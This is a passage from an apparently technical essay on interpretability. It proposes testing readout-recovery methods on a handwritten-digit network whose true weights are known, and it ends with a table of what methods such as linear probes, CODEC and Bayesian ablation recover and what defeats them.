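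A network that classifies handwritten digits would be a good place to start. The researcher would define d as the difference between the network's logits for "3" and "5", and record every unit in the last hidden layer. The network computes d as a weighted sum of these units, so the researcher can look up the true weights. The digit dataset has about 6,000 training images of the number 3, which is plenty for 100 units. Using only those images holds the right answer fixed, so the variation comes from differences in handwriting. Units that are inactive for every 3 would have to be left out.

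This version should be easy, so the informative part is making the problem harder in stages:

- Hide half of the units, or nine tenths of them.
- Add exact copies of some units, including copies that the network doesn't read.
- Replace d with the two-way choice, using images poor enough that the network makes mistakes.
- Move to an earlier layer, where d is no longer a weighted sum and later units can compensate for a removal.

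At each stage, the researcher would use half of the images to predict how much d will change when single units, pairs and larger groups take their values from another image of a 3, then test the predictions on the other half. The predictions should do better than a ranking by decision correlation alone, and should be zero for the unread copies.

Lindsay warns that adding noise to a network that has none for such a test would make the results depend on how the experimenter added it. Using the natural variation in handwritten digits avoids that choice, though this variation differs from the noise in a brain. She also prefers networks whose workings nobody knows in advance, because an analyst who knows the right answer may steer the analysis towards it. A researcher could use the digit network to find out when the method fails, then make predictions for a less familiar network before removing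 anything from it.

### What each method recovers

| Method | What it recovers | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-variable correlation | How similar two populations are along their best decision axes | A network that reads a different axis, or uses directions with little variance |
| Canonical correlation | Combinations of units that vary with behaviour | Too few samples, or activity that only follows the behaviour |
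| Co-activation groups | Groups of features whose joint removal or amplification changes the answer predictably | Unread features active at the same words, and important ones active at different words |
| CODEC | Groups of channels that together raise an output | Influences that cancel, and channels that raise every logit equally |
| Bayesian ablation | Sets of units that are enough for a task, including redundant ones | The number of possible sets, and scores that treat each unit separately |
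| Linear probes | A direction that predicts the answer | Unread copies and, without a penalty, directions that hardly vary |
| Inverted decision correlations | Readout weights, if the decision is a weighted sum of recorded features | Unrecorded features, near-copies and decisions that depend on combinations |
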